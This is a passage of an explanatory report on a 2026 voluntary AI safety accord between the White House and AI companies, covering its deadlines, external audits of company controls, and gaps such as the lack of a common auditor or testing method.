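The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the Accord with a June order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. A federal task force announced on October 4 was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

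Reuters reported that officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord more concrete, but four weeks is very little time to hire an auditor and negotiate deep access, especially if OpenAI's experience with Apollo is typical. Companies will also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

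The auditor's task is also narrower than checking the indicators. The four clauses, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, contain no threshold, and the auditor has to judge only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". One of those controls is monitoring capabilities, so an auditor could reasonably ask to rerun some capability tests, but checking a FLOP count or a loss would probably need a further agreement.

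The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Altman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has suggested discussing pretraining loss as part of that effort. If they agreed on how to count compute, measure loss and report test conditions, their auditors would at least be checking the same quantities.
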